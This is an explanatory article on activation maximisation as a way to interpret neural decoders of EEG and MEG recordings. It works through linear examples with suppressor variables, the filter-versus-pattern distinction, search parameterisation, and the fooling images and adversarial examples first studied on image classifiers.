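# Activation maximisation for neural decoders: what optimised inputs show and where they mislead

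## How activation maximisation is applied to a neural decoder

A neural decoder is a trained network that takes in a recording of brain activity and predicts something about the person it came from, such as the key they pressed or their age. Activation maximisation is a way to find out what such a network responds to. A researcher freezes the network's weights, picks one of its outputs and adjusts an artificial recording until that output is as high as it will go. Researchers read the resulting signal, called the optimised input, as a picture of what the network has learned, although no brain produced it. Whether that reading is justified depends on how they set up the search and how the network behaves on signals unlike its training data.

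### What a decoder takes in and gives out

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to measure the faint magnetic fields that cortical neurons generate. For electrocorticography (ECoG), a surgeon lays a grid of electrodes directly on the brain's surface. All three track activity at a scale of milliseconds and differ mostly in how precisely they locate it. Csaky (2023), in *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, explains that the skull and scalp distort the EEG signal. They distort MEG less, but its few hundred sensors still average over millions of neurons. ECoG records populations of tens of thousands of neurons, mostly in patients who need surgery anyway. EEG and MEG recordings also contain many signals from outside the brain, including blinks, heartbeats and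 power-line interference, and a decoder may well depend on some of them.

The decoder receives the recording as an array of numbers, with a row for each channel (sensor) and a column for each time point. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded people typing Spanish sentences with a 306-channel MEG system at 1,000 samples per second. They kept frequencies between 0.1 and 20 Hz, reduced the rate to 50 samples per second and extracted a half-second window around each key press. Each window has 306 channels and 25 time points, or 7,650 numbers. Researchers still call this filtered array a raw signal because its entries are sensor values over time, not computed features such as the power in a frequency band.

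The decoder of Lévy and colleagues estimates probabilities for 29 classes of key from each window. Other decoders return either a single number, such as an age, or an embedding, which is a long vector whose position in a space represents a meaning. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) maps the MEG response to a whole sentence into such a space and then turns the predicted vector back into text.

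Brain2Qwerty v2 is a current system of this kind. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, trained it on MEG from nine people, who typed 22,000 sentences in ten hours of recording each. It gets 39% of words wrong on average. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) says it decodes raw brain signals directly, with no hand-built stage for detecting neural events, and reports a word accuracy of 78% for the best participant. According to *Text Without Typing*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, one network turns the recording into characters, a second groups these into word embeddings, and a fine-tuned language model corrects the sentence. The character network would be the natural target for activation maximisation, because the language model adds knowledge of English that does not come from the recording.

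Accuracy figures do not show what a decoder relies on. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) found that decoding the words of perceived speech jointly, instead of one by one, raised balanced accuracy on MEG from 9.5% to 22.3%. When the researchers replaced the MEG with synthetic signals unrelated to brain activity, almost all of the gain remained, because the timing of the words was enough to produce it. Lévy and colleagues studied what their decoder relied on by examining its mistakes. Its wrong letters tended to be close to the correct key on the keyboard, so they inferred that it depends mainly on motor activity. Activation maximisation addresses the question more directly, by examining the input signal itself.

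### The objective and the search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and gave it its name. They looked for the input of a fixed size that most strongly activates one unit of an image network. Many later versions replace the fixed size with a penalty. For a decoder with several outputs the problem then reads:

x* = argmax over x of [ u·f(x) − λR(x) ]

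Activation maximisation searches over input arrays x for the one, x*, that maximises u·f(x) − λR(x). The decoder's output f(x) is a list of K numbers, taken before any conversion to probabilities. The output direction u is a vector of K numbers that determines which combination of outputs the search maximises, since u·f(x) multiplies each output by the matching entry of u and adds the products. The penalty R(x) grows as the input becomes larger, rougher or otherwise less acceptable, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much the penalty counts.

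If u is 1 for the letter K and 0 everywhere else, the search maximises only the output for K. If u is 1 for "left hand" and −1 for "right hand", it maximises the difference between those two outputs. An age decoder has one output, so u = 1 gives a signal for which the decoder predicts an old brain, and u = −1 gives one for which it predicts a young brain. When the output is an embedding, individual coordinates seldom have a clear meaning, so u is usually a vector with many nonzero entries, such as the embedding of a particular word. Doubling the length of u has the same effect on x* as halving λ, so a fair comparison between two directions needs vectors of equal length.

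The search itself is gradient ascent:

1. Choose the output direction u, the penalty R and its weight λ.
2. Choose a starting input. Erhan and colleagues drew every pixel at random. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from all zeros, which for a brain recording centred on zero means a flat line on every channel.
3. Run the input through the decoder and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to x. This gives, for every channel and time point, the rate at which the objective would change if that one value rose slightly. Training computes gradients by the same backward pass, but uses them to change the weights, which now stay as they are.
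4. Move the input a small step along the gradient: x ← x + η[∇ₓ(u·f(x)) − λ∇ₓR(x)], where η is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the objective hardly rises any more, or for a set number of rounds. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000 rounds throughout.

Erhan and colleagues used no penalty term. Instead, they rescaled the image after each step so that its norm matched the average in the dataset. They let individual pixel values fall outside the range in the data because forcing them back gave worse images. The search can also adjust variables other than the signal's samples, such as Fourier coefficients from which a formula builds the signal. This choice of variables, called the parameterisation, affects which inputs the search reaches.

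### Scores before and after the softmax

The last layer of a classifier produces one unbounded score per class, the logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

A search can increase a class's probability by raising that class's logit or by lowering the others. In a decoder with three classes, logits of 2, −6 and −6 give the first class a probability of 0.999, while logits of 8, 5 and 5 give it only 0.91, even though its logit is higher. A search that maximises the probability may therefore return a signal that mostly lowers the other logits. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit for this reason. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less striking.

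Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from logits, but they were less sure why. Their alternative explanation is that the softmax is harder to optimise through. The algebra gives this some support, since the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero when the probability is close to 0 or 1, so the search barely moves. But they tried a reformulation meant to ease the optimisation and saw no improvement, so the question remains open.

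An image that maximises a class's logit may show nothing particular to that class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image which maximises "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. They prefer the softmax, or its logarithm, when the aim is to see what distinguishes one class from the others, and Olah and colleagues agree that probabilities can be a principled target once a strong generative model keeps the images realistic. Adding the same amount to all the logits also leaves every probability unchanged, so the usual training loss does not determine their common level, and a search on one logit can gain by raising all of them together. With two classes, setting u to the difference between the logits avoids this problem, because that difference alone determines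 the probability. It also does not flatten out at the extremes.

### Why the search needs a limit, and what it can miss

Without a penalty or a bound, the maximisation problem often has no solution. In a linear decoder without a constant term, doubling the input doubles the score, and the scores of many deep networks also rise roughly linearly at large amplitudes. The search would therefore keep raising the voltages beyond anything a head could produce. Limiting the input's overall size prevents this but solves little else. In image networks, searches under such a weak constraint tend to produce unrecognisable high-frequency noise.

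Even with a good penalty, gradient ascent finds only a local optimum, and a deep network's output generally has many, so the result can depend on where the search starts. Erhan and colleagues ran each search from nine random starts, on networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on natural image patches of 12 by 12. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. The starts no longer agreed on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked so well at first only because the data were simple. A half-second of MEG with 7,650 values may not be so simple, so the result from a single start is weak evidence.

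Getting similar images from different starting points can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues note that this often happens even though a unit may respond to several quite different things; one face-detecting unit responded to both human and lion faces. The optimised input shows something that drives the output but may leave out other things that also drive it.

### Saliency maps and real examples

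A saliency map marks the values in a given recording to which the decoder's output is most sensitive. Simonyan and colleagues compute it from the gradient of the class score at that input, in a single backward pass. Activation maximisation would have the same first gradient if it started from that recording with no penalty. The saliency map describes the decoder's behaviour only near the recording, whereas activation maximisation keeps changing the input and ends with a signal that was never recorded. A map might show that three sensors over the left motor cortex mattered in this trial, but not which waveform on those sensors would maximise the class score.

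Another option is to search the available recordings for the real example with the largest value of u·f(x). This is easy to do, and the result is certain to be something a brain and a scanner can produce. Lower-ranked examples also show what activates the output moderately, which an optimised input does not. But Erhan and colleagues saw no clear rule for how many examples to keep or how to combine them. It is also hard to tell which part of an example matters. Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, where a viewer cannot tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible. This is even harder with an EEG window, because a viewer cannot even list what is in it.

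The main argument for optimisation is that it addresses this ambiguity. Olah and colleagues write that it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Suppose that typists tended to blink when they reached for a distant key. Real windows for that key would then usually contain a blink along with the motor activity, whether or not the decoder used the blink. A search that starts from a flat signal is pushed towards adding a blink only if blinks raise the score. However, the search isolates a cause of the decoder's output, which may not be a signal the brain produces when the person presses the key. Even a linear decoder can put weight on a channel merely to cancel noise.

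### Inputs the network never saw

The main concern with activation maximisation is that it searches through arrays that are not recordings, although the decoder was trained only on recordings. An input is out-of-distribution if the process that produced the training data would almost never produce it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. It can confidently label the airplane as a cat or a dog if the picture shares some feature that separates the two. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025), in *phepy*, add that a model's error on such inputs is potentially unbounded.

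An input can lie at the centre of the data and still be out of distribution, because the data would almost never produce it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the example of images drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around uniform grey. The grey image has the highest probability density, yet almost no sample looks like it. With d independent values of equal spread, nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations from the centre, which is about 87 for 7,650 values. A flat MEG window is similarly atypical, so a search that starts from zeros starts out of distribution. Rescaling the input to the average size of the data puts it at the right distance from the centre, but does not ensure that its shape resembles a recording.

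The windows of Lévy and colleagues show how easily a search can leave the range of the training data. Their filter removed most activity above 20 Hz, but a window with 50 samples per second can represent rhythms up to 25 Hz. The decoder still responds to activity in that top band, although its training data contained very little there, and only the penalty in the objective could keep the search out of it. Because the search moves towards inputs that raise the output, gradient ascent is liable to end up wherever the network's response to unfamiliar inputs is far too high. Zhu and Cangelosi call the results of unconstrained searches on images "neural illusions".

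Li and colleagues argue that a decoder's own confidence cannot be relied on to expose an unrealistic input, because a network can learn to tell its classes apart without learning what separates all of them from everything else. They trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by how far the network's internal features lay from those of the training images. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

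## A linear decoder worked out by hand

With a deep network, it is hard to tell how much of an optimised input comes from the network and how much from the constraint on the search. A linear decoder with two channels has an exact solution, which makes these contributions easy to separate. The example below applies four common constraints to the same perfect decoder. Each constraint gives a different optimised input, and only one of these inputs shows where the signal is.

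### A channel that helps without carrying the signal

Let s be a brain signal with variance 1, and let n be interference with variance 4 that is independent of s. Both have a mean of zero. Channel 1 records x₁ = s + n. Channel 2 records x₂ = n/2, like a reference sensor too far from the head to pick up brain activity. The decoder has the weights w = (1, −2), so its output is

w·x = x₁ − 2x₂ = (s + n) − n = s

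The decoder recovers the signal exactly. Channel 1 has a correlation of only 0.45 with s, because four fifths of its variance is interference, and channel 2 has no correlation with s. The decoder uses channel 2 only to subtract the interference from channel 1.

Channel 2 is a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves the prediction although it is not predictive on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure and not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may predict the disease better if it corrects for age. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain that a suppressor can help because the signal and the interference, though independent, become dependent once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 3 and n is 2, then s must be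 1.

They also derived the best weights for telling two classes apart when the signal is on channel 1 and the noise on the two channels is correlated. The ratio w₂/w₁ equals −c·σ₁/σ₂, where c is the correlation between the noise on the two channels and σ₁ and σ₂ are its standard deviations. The ratio does not depend on the strength of the signal. Here c = 1, σ₁ = 2 and σ₂ = 1, so the ratio is −2, as in the example. A fainter copy of the interference needs a larger negative weight. If channel 2 recorded n/10, its weight would have to be −10.

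### Four constraints and four optimised inputs

The output w·x has no maximum unless something limits x. One option is to limit the input's length to at most 1, so that x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 (an L2 ball). Among vectors of equal length, the one that points in the same direction as w gives the largest output. The optimised input is therefore (1, −2)/√5, a scaled copy of the weights.

An L1 constraint limits the sum of absolute values, here |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. Increasing x₁ by 1 raises the output by 1, while decreasing x₂ by 1 raises it by 2. The output is therefore largest at (0, −1). This input is as sparse as possible, but its only active channel contains no signal.

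If each channel has its own limit, |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1, the channels do not trade off against each other. Each one goes to its limit with the sign of its weight, so the optimised input is (1, −1) and the two channels look equally important.

The remaining constraint comes from the data. The covariance matrix of the recordings is Σ = [[5, 2], [2, 1]]: the channels have variances of 5 and 1, and their covariance is 2. The condition xᵀΣ⁻¹x ≤ 1 allows large values in directions in which the recordings vary a lot and only small values in the others. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −2], [−2, 5]], so

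xᵀΣ⁻¹x = x₁² − 4x₁x₂ + 5x₂² = (x₁ − 2x₂)² + x₂² = s² + (n/2)²

The constraint therefore limits the signal and the interference together, each measured in its own standard deviations. Because the output equals s, any interference in the input uses up part of the limit without raising the output. The best input is therefore (1, 0), where s = 1 and n = 0. For any linear decoder, the input that maximises the output under this constraint is proportional to Σw.

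Every input in this example corresponds to exactly one combination of signal and interference, since n = 2x₂ and s = x₁ − 2x₂:

| Constraint | Optimised input | Signal s (= output) | Interference n |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 ball | (0.45, −0.89) | 2.24 | −1.79 |
| L1 ball | (0, −1) | 2 | −2 |
| Limit per channel | (1, −1) | 3 | −2 |
| Data covariance | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The constraints allow inputs of different sizes, so only their directions are comparable. The L1 result is a recording in which the signal is at two standard deviations and the interference at one, and the two cancel on channel 1. If s and n are normally distributed, about 8% of recordings are at least as far from the centre, so the input is realistic and a test for out-of-distribution inputs would not flag it. It would still be a mistake to read it as a map of where the signal is.

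Adding a third sensor that was off during training makes the example produce an unrealistic input as well. The sensor always recorded zero, so training did not change its weight, which still has its random starting value of, say, 3. Maximising over the L2 ball now gives (1, −2, 3)/√14, and over the L1 ball (0, 0, 1). Both put the largest value on a channel about which the decoder has learned nothing. But Σw is still (1, 0, 0), because the third channel has no variance in the data. Frequencies above 20 Hz are a milder case in the typing data of Lévy and colleagues, who had largely filtered them out.

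### What a sparsity penalty does

A penalty on the sum of absolute values differs from an L1 ball in one respect: used alone, it gives no sensible answer for a linear decoder. The objective is w·x − λ(|x₁| + |x₂|), which splits into a separate term for each channel:

(x₁ − λ|x₁|) + (−2x₂ − λ|x₂|)

Each term is a straight line on either side of zero. If λ is above 2, both terms fall as their channels move away from zero in either direction, so the best input is all zeros. If λ is between 1 and 2, channel 1 stays at zero while the term for channel 2 keeps rising as x₂ becomes more negative. If λ is below 1, both channels grow without limit. At exactly λ = 2, every negative value of x₂ does as well as zero. A search with such a penalty would return either all zeros or an input whose size depends on when the researcher stopped it.

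Adding an L2 penalty solves this. The objective becomes

w·x − λ(|x₁| + |x₂|) − (μ/2)(x₁² + x₂²)

A channel with weight wᵢ should have the same sign as its weight, and it then contributes (|wᵢ| − λ)|xᵢ| − (μ/2)xᵢ². If |wᵢ| is at most λ, this is never positive and the best value is zero. Otherwise the derivative is zero at |xᵢ| = (|wᵢ| − λ)/μ. Together these give

xᵢ = sign(wᵢ) · max(|wᵢ| − λ, 0) / μ

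This rule, called soft-thresholding, moves every weight towards zero by λ and sets weights of magnitude λ or less to zero. With λ = 1.5 and μ = 1, channel 1 drops out and channel 2 becomes −(2 − 1.5) = −0.5, so the optimised input is (0, −0.5). With λ = 0.5 it would be (0.5, −1.5), and without a sparsity penalty (1, −2). A stronger penalty increases channel 2's share of the input until it is the only channel left.

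The result also depends on the units. If the researcher rescales both channels to a variance of 1, the weight on channel 1 becomes √5, or 2.24, while that on channel 2 remains −2. The L1 ball then selects channel 1, which is the right one. Rescaling is common and worth doing, but it is a fragile solution. If two neighbouring sensors both record s + n and the decoder splits the weight evenly between them, each has a weight of only 1.12 after rescaling, and the L1 ball selects the reference sensor again. Neighbouring MEG sensors record much the same activity, so the L1 ball can easily select interference that a single sensor picks up over a signal spread across many sensors.

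### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described this problem for decoders in general in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish between the filter, the weights that extract a signal from the channels, and the pattern, how strongly and with which sign the signal appears in each channel. In the example, the filter is (1, −2) and the pattern is (1, 0). A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel everything else, and a single weight does not show which of the two it is for.

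They also showed how to calculate the pattern from the filter. For a decoder with one output ŝ = w·x, write the recording as

x = aŝ + ε

where a is the pattern and ε is whatever remains. The assumption is that ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging over the recordings gives E[xŝ] = a·var(ŝ). Since ŝ = xᵀw, the left side is E[xxᵀ]w, which is Σw. The pattern is therefore

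a = Σw / var(ŝ)

In the example, Σw = (5 − 4, 2 − 2) = (1, 0) and the variance is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which has the same direction as the optimised input under the covariance constraint. For a linear decoder, activation maximisation therefore returns the filter if the researcher limits the length of the input, and the pattern if the limit is based on the covariance of the data.

For several outputs the formula is A = Σ W Σŝ⁻¹, where each column of W is a filter, each column of A is a pattern and Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. The outputs must be linearly independent. If they are correlated, maximising a single output under the covariance constraint gives a column of ΣW, which mixes several patterns. The optimum is the pattern for one output only when the output direction u is the matching column of Σŝ⁻¹.

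Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, in which a distractor was six times as strong as the signal. They trained linear classifiers whose weights had a correlation with the true pattern of 0.44 for ordinary logistic regression, 0.65 with a sparsity penalty on the weights and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. After conversion, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for all of them. Every filter had large weights in a corner of the sensor grid that contained only the distractor, and these weights were consistent enough across datasets to pass a significance test, so repeating an analysis would not have exposed the error.

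The true patterns in real EEG are unknown, but estimated patterns can be checked against physics, because a small patch of active cortex produces a smooth field on the scalp. The researchers extracted five alpha rhythms (8 to 13 Hz) from a person resting with closed eyes. The field from a single source in the brain correlated with each pattern at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the filters at only 0.27 to 0.56. All the filters had their largest weights over the centre of the head, although three of the five rhythms came from the back.

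They argue that sparse weights do not help, because a sparse filter can extract a signal that appears on many channels, and a signal on a single channel can need a filter that is not sparse. The example shows the second case. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) adds that even a sparse decoder may have to keep its suppressors to perform well. Someone who expects the signal to be on few channels can instead apply the sparsity penalty to the pattern, by predicting each channel from ŝ and penalising the coefficients.

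The assumption about ε concerns the decoder's output, not the true signal, and the formula satisfies it automatically. Every linear decoder therefore has a pattern, even a bad one. Suppose training had minimised the mean squared error plus a penalty of w₁² + w₂². The weights would then be (0.25, −0.25) and the output (s + n/2)/4, which still contains interference. Σw would be (0.75, 0.25), so channel 2 would appear in the pattern at a third of the strength of channel 1. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking the decoding accuracy before interpreting a pattern. They also note that a pattern will include channels that reflect other brain processes if those processes are correlated with the one under study.

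A more basic limitation is that the pattern may reveal little about the decoder. If a single-output decoder is trained by ordinary least squares, Σw is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the target, which anyone can compute without training a decoder. The relation is not exact with penalties or other loss functions, but in general the filter describes what the decoder computes, while the pattern describes the data it works on. The filter (1, −2) correctly describes how this decoder works and is misleading only when read as a picture of the signal.

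Researchers have since used the conversion in many decoders. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to linear classifiers to estimate which areas of the cortex contributed to their decisions. In neural networks, the conversion can be applied to the weights of a first layer that combines the sensors linearly. *Convolutional neural networks decode finger movements in motor sequence learning* does this for MEG, and Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech*, compute the covariance after applying the network's temporal filters. The converted weights show which sources the first layer picks up, but not what the later layers do with them. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, a guide to linear speech models, recommends using converted weights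 only for interpretation, since they are not guaranteed to predict new brain responses well.

### Changing the variables of the search

A researcher can also obtain the pattern without an explicit covariance constraint, by changing the parameterisation. Suppose the search adjusts a vector z, builds the input as x = Az with a fixed matrix A, and keeps the length of z at or below 1. The output is w·Az = (Aᵀw)·z, which is largest when z points along Aᵀw. The optimised input is then proportional to

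x = AAᵀw

If A is the identity matrix, this is the filter again. If AAᵀ = Σ, it is the pattern. In the example, let z₁ = s and z₂ = n/2, both with variance 1. Then x₁ = z₁ + 2z₂ and x₂ = z₂, so A = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and AAᵀ = Σ. The output in these variables is z₁, so the search raises z₁, leaves z₂ unchanged, and arrives at (1, 0). With real data, s and n are unknown, but any matrix with AAᵀ = Σ gives the same result, and standard methods such as the Cholesky decomposition compute one from the measured covariance.

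The same algebra shows how a parameterisation changes each step of the search. If g is the gradient with respect to x, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀg, so a gradient step of size η in z changes x by ηAAᵀg instead of ηg. *Feature Visualization* calls this preconditioning and describes it as following the steepest direction under a different notion of distance. Preconditioning changes the path and speed of the search, but not where the optima are.

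It therefore matters whether the limit applies to z or to x. With a limit on z, the search ends at the pattern. If the search uses the same A but penalises the input by ½(x₁² + x₂²), the optimum is the filter, (1, −2). Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.1, 0), which is proportional to the pattern, and the second to (0.15, −0.02). By step 20 the input is (0.40, −0.54), and after 300 steps it is within 1% of the filter. The same search would support opposite conclusions about channel 2 depending on when it stopped. A deep network has many optima, so the parameterisation can also affect which one the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether this happened in its image networks or whether the searches were just faster.

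A popular parameterisation, which is a special case of x = Az, multiplies Fourier coefficients by 1/f, where f is the frequency. If a signal's statistics do not change over time, its Fourier components are uncorrelated (apart from edge effects), so the covariance matrix reduces to the power at each frequency. The matching A multiplies each coefficient by the square root of that power and then converts the result into a time series. Multiplying by 1/f therefore suits signals whose power falls as 1/f², as it roughly does in natural images. Compared with a search on the samples themselves, this parameterisation multiplies each frequency in the optimised input by 1/f², which favours low frequencies.

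The spectra of brain recordings often have a peak in the alpha range, and preprocessing changes them further. MEG data low-pass filtered at 20 Hz have almost no power at 25 Hz, but a 1/f scaling would still give 25 Hz about a sixth of the weight of 10 Hz. Using the measured spectrum avoids this.

The scaling also does not account for correlations between channels. In the example, scaling both channels would smooth the waveforms but leave the ratio between them at 1 to −2. An optimised recording could then have realistic EEG waveforms but still have the scalp distribution of a filter. Colours in images raise the same problem, and *Feature Visualization* handles it by measuring the correlations between colours in the training images and building them into A. A decoder with 306 MEG sensors needs the correlations between its sensors built in the same way.

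### What carries over to nonlinear decoders

Many deep networks consist of linear operations and rectifiers (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. For small enough changes to the input, such a network is a linear decoder with the gradient as its filter. A search that starts from a flat signal therefore begins by moving along this filter, including any suppressors. As the input changes, different rectifiers become active, which changes the filter.

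In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) tested whether the difference between filters and patterns matters inside a deep image network, VGG-16. For each neuron, they estimated the part of its input that accounted for its output, subtracted it, and measured how well the rest predicted the output. When they used the neuron's weights as the direction of the signal, the subtraction removed some of the information about the output in the first layer, but in higher layers it did hardly better than using a random direction. Patterns calculated from covariances removed much more of the information, which suggests that the weights in these layers largely serve to cancel distractors.

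The linear formula, however, left a considerable correlation behind in the last layers. A neuron with a rectifier has to cancel distractors only when it is active, so its inputs may need separate patterns for when it is active and when it is not. The researchers also covered up parts of images in order of their estimated importance and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. On this test, importance maps based on the linear pattern did worse than maps based on the weights, while maps based on separate patterns did best by a wide margin.

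Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example in which a single pattern fails completely. Three channels record x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is interference. The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so an ideal decoder computes

f(x) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), whose third component, for the suppressor channel, is usually not zero. But the output has zero covariance with each of the three channels, because a high s₁ is as likely to go with one class as with the other, so the pattern formula would imply that no channel matters.

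To solve this, they approximate the decoder with a linear one around a particular recording and compute the pattern from similar recordings. In this example, that reduces the importance of channel 3 to almost zero. If the neighbourhood is too small, however, the recordings in it vary about equally in all directions and the pattern becomes the gradient again. On a benchmark of simple shapes in noisy images, the method did better than other explanation methods on the nonlinear tasks, but when the shapes moved around in smooth noise, ordinary edge detection was about as good or better.

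Activation maximisation has an exact solution for this decoder too. With an L2 ball, the input that maximises f is (0.71, 0.71, 0) or its negative, where the suppressor is zero. The input that minimises f, and so represents the other class, is (0.41, −0.41, −0.82) or its negative, where the suppressor has the largest magnitude. This is because s₁ and s₂ now have opposite signs, so the interference can partly cancel them on both channels, which allows a stronger signal within the same limit. Someone comparing the two inputs would conclude that channel 3 distinguishes the classes, although it contains only interference.

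The covariance constraint removes the suppressor from both optimised inputs. If s₁ and s₂ have a variance of 1, it limits s₁² + s₂² + d²/var(d). The output does not depend on d, so any interference would use up part of that limit without increasing the output. The optimised inputs are therefore (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). The formula Σw does not carry over to nonlinear decoders, but the constraint still removes interference if the recording is an invertible linear mixture of signals and interference that are uncorrelated with each other, and the output depends only on the signals. The assumption about the output is the weaker one, because a trained network will have learned to cancel interference only approximately, and only for the kinds of recordings it has seen.

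Covariance is also a crude description of brain recordings. It treats a signal and its upside-down copy as equally likely, although a blink always deflects the voltage at a forehead electrode in the same direction. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a more general approach, which replaces the L2 penalty with a model p(x) of how probable each input is. The search then maximises the output plus log p(x). If p is a normal distribution with covariance Σ, log p(x) equals −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant, and for a linear decoder the search again returns the pattern. A more flexible model can rule out upside-down blinks. But if it fits the data too closely, the search mostly maximises p(x) and returns a typical recording whatever the decoder has learned, which could hide the faults a researcher is looking for.

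## Image classifiers: meaningless patterns and the constraints that remove them

Researchers developed activation maximisation mainly on image classifiers, where its failures are easy to see because people can tell at a glance whether an optimised image looks like a dog. They cannot tell at a glance whether an optimised EEG trace looks like an imagined hand movement. Early searches often returned images that the classifier scored extremely highly but that did not resemble any recognisable object. Most remedies restrict the search, so the image's appearance depends partly on the restriction.

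### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

Simonyan and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised the class logit minus λ‖x‖², where x is the difference between the image and the average training image. The penalty moves every pixel towards the average at each step, so a pixel stays away from the average only where the gradient of the logit continues to oppose the penalty. The resulting images contained recognisable parts, such as dog faces and fox ears, but these were often repeated across the image. Simonyan and colleagues did not report the network's confidence.

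Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, measured classifiers' confidence. They tested AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier whose top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test images, and LeNet, which misclassified 0.94% of handwritten digits. Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It stores the best image so far for each class and makes random changes to one of them. The changed image then replaces the stored image for any class to which the classifier assigns it a higher probability. One version changed pixel values directly, starting from noise. Another changed a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to give symmetrical and repetitive patterns.

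The researchers had hoped for recognisable images, but in fewer than 50 generations LeNet assigned a probability of at least 99.99% to images that looked like static, for every digit. Direct pixel changes worked less well on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations the median probability over the 1,000 classes was 21.6%, although 45 classes had images at 99% or more. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.1% after only 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for real photographs. Gradient ascent on the class probability also reached 99.99%, again with mostly unrecognisable images.

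Many of these images still had features of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had orange on blue. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements, the probability often fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised the score, even though real objects seldom have them. A classifier only has to tell its classes apart, and one feature that no other class shares can be enough. An optimised image can therefore show a feature that the network learned from its training data, in a combination that the data never contained.

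Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much the images depended on the particular network. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the label for about 64% of the images, but both gave a probability above 99% to only 6%. Agreement on labels fell to about 20% between two different architectures. What the search finds therefore depends partly on the data the networks share and partly on the individual network.

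Adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra class helped only in part. LeNet was as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining as before. For AlexNet, one round cut the median probability given to fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class, because the same kind of pattern-making network had produced them. AlexNet had learned to recognise such patterns, which does not protect it against other strange images.

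### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such inputs by solving almost the same problem as activation maximisation. For a photograph x and a wrong class, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the network put x + r in that class, while keeping all pixels within their valid range. They got AlexNet to label ordinary photographs as ostriches with an average change of 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which people can hardly see. An unpenalised search for "ostrich" uses the same gradients and differs only in that it starts elsewhere and doesn't have to stay close to a photograph.

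Such small changes are enough partly because images have so many pixels. In a linear classifier with d weights of equal magnitude a, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εad. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and shift the score by about εa√d. AlexNet takes 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 values, so a coordinated change would be about 393 times as effective as a random one. For a MEG window of 7,650 values the factor is about 87. Deep networks behave similarly in experiments, although they are not linear. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a small network to zero with changes of about 0.06 per pixel, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%.

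Nguyen and colleagues attribute their fooling images to how classifiers divide the space of possible images among classes. The region for each class can be far larger than the area its training examples occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets a high probability for the class even if it is nothing like the examples. A model of how probable each image itself is could in principle detect such images.

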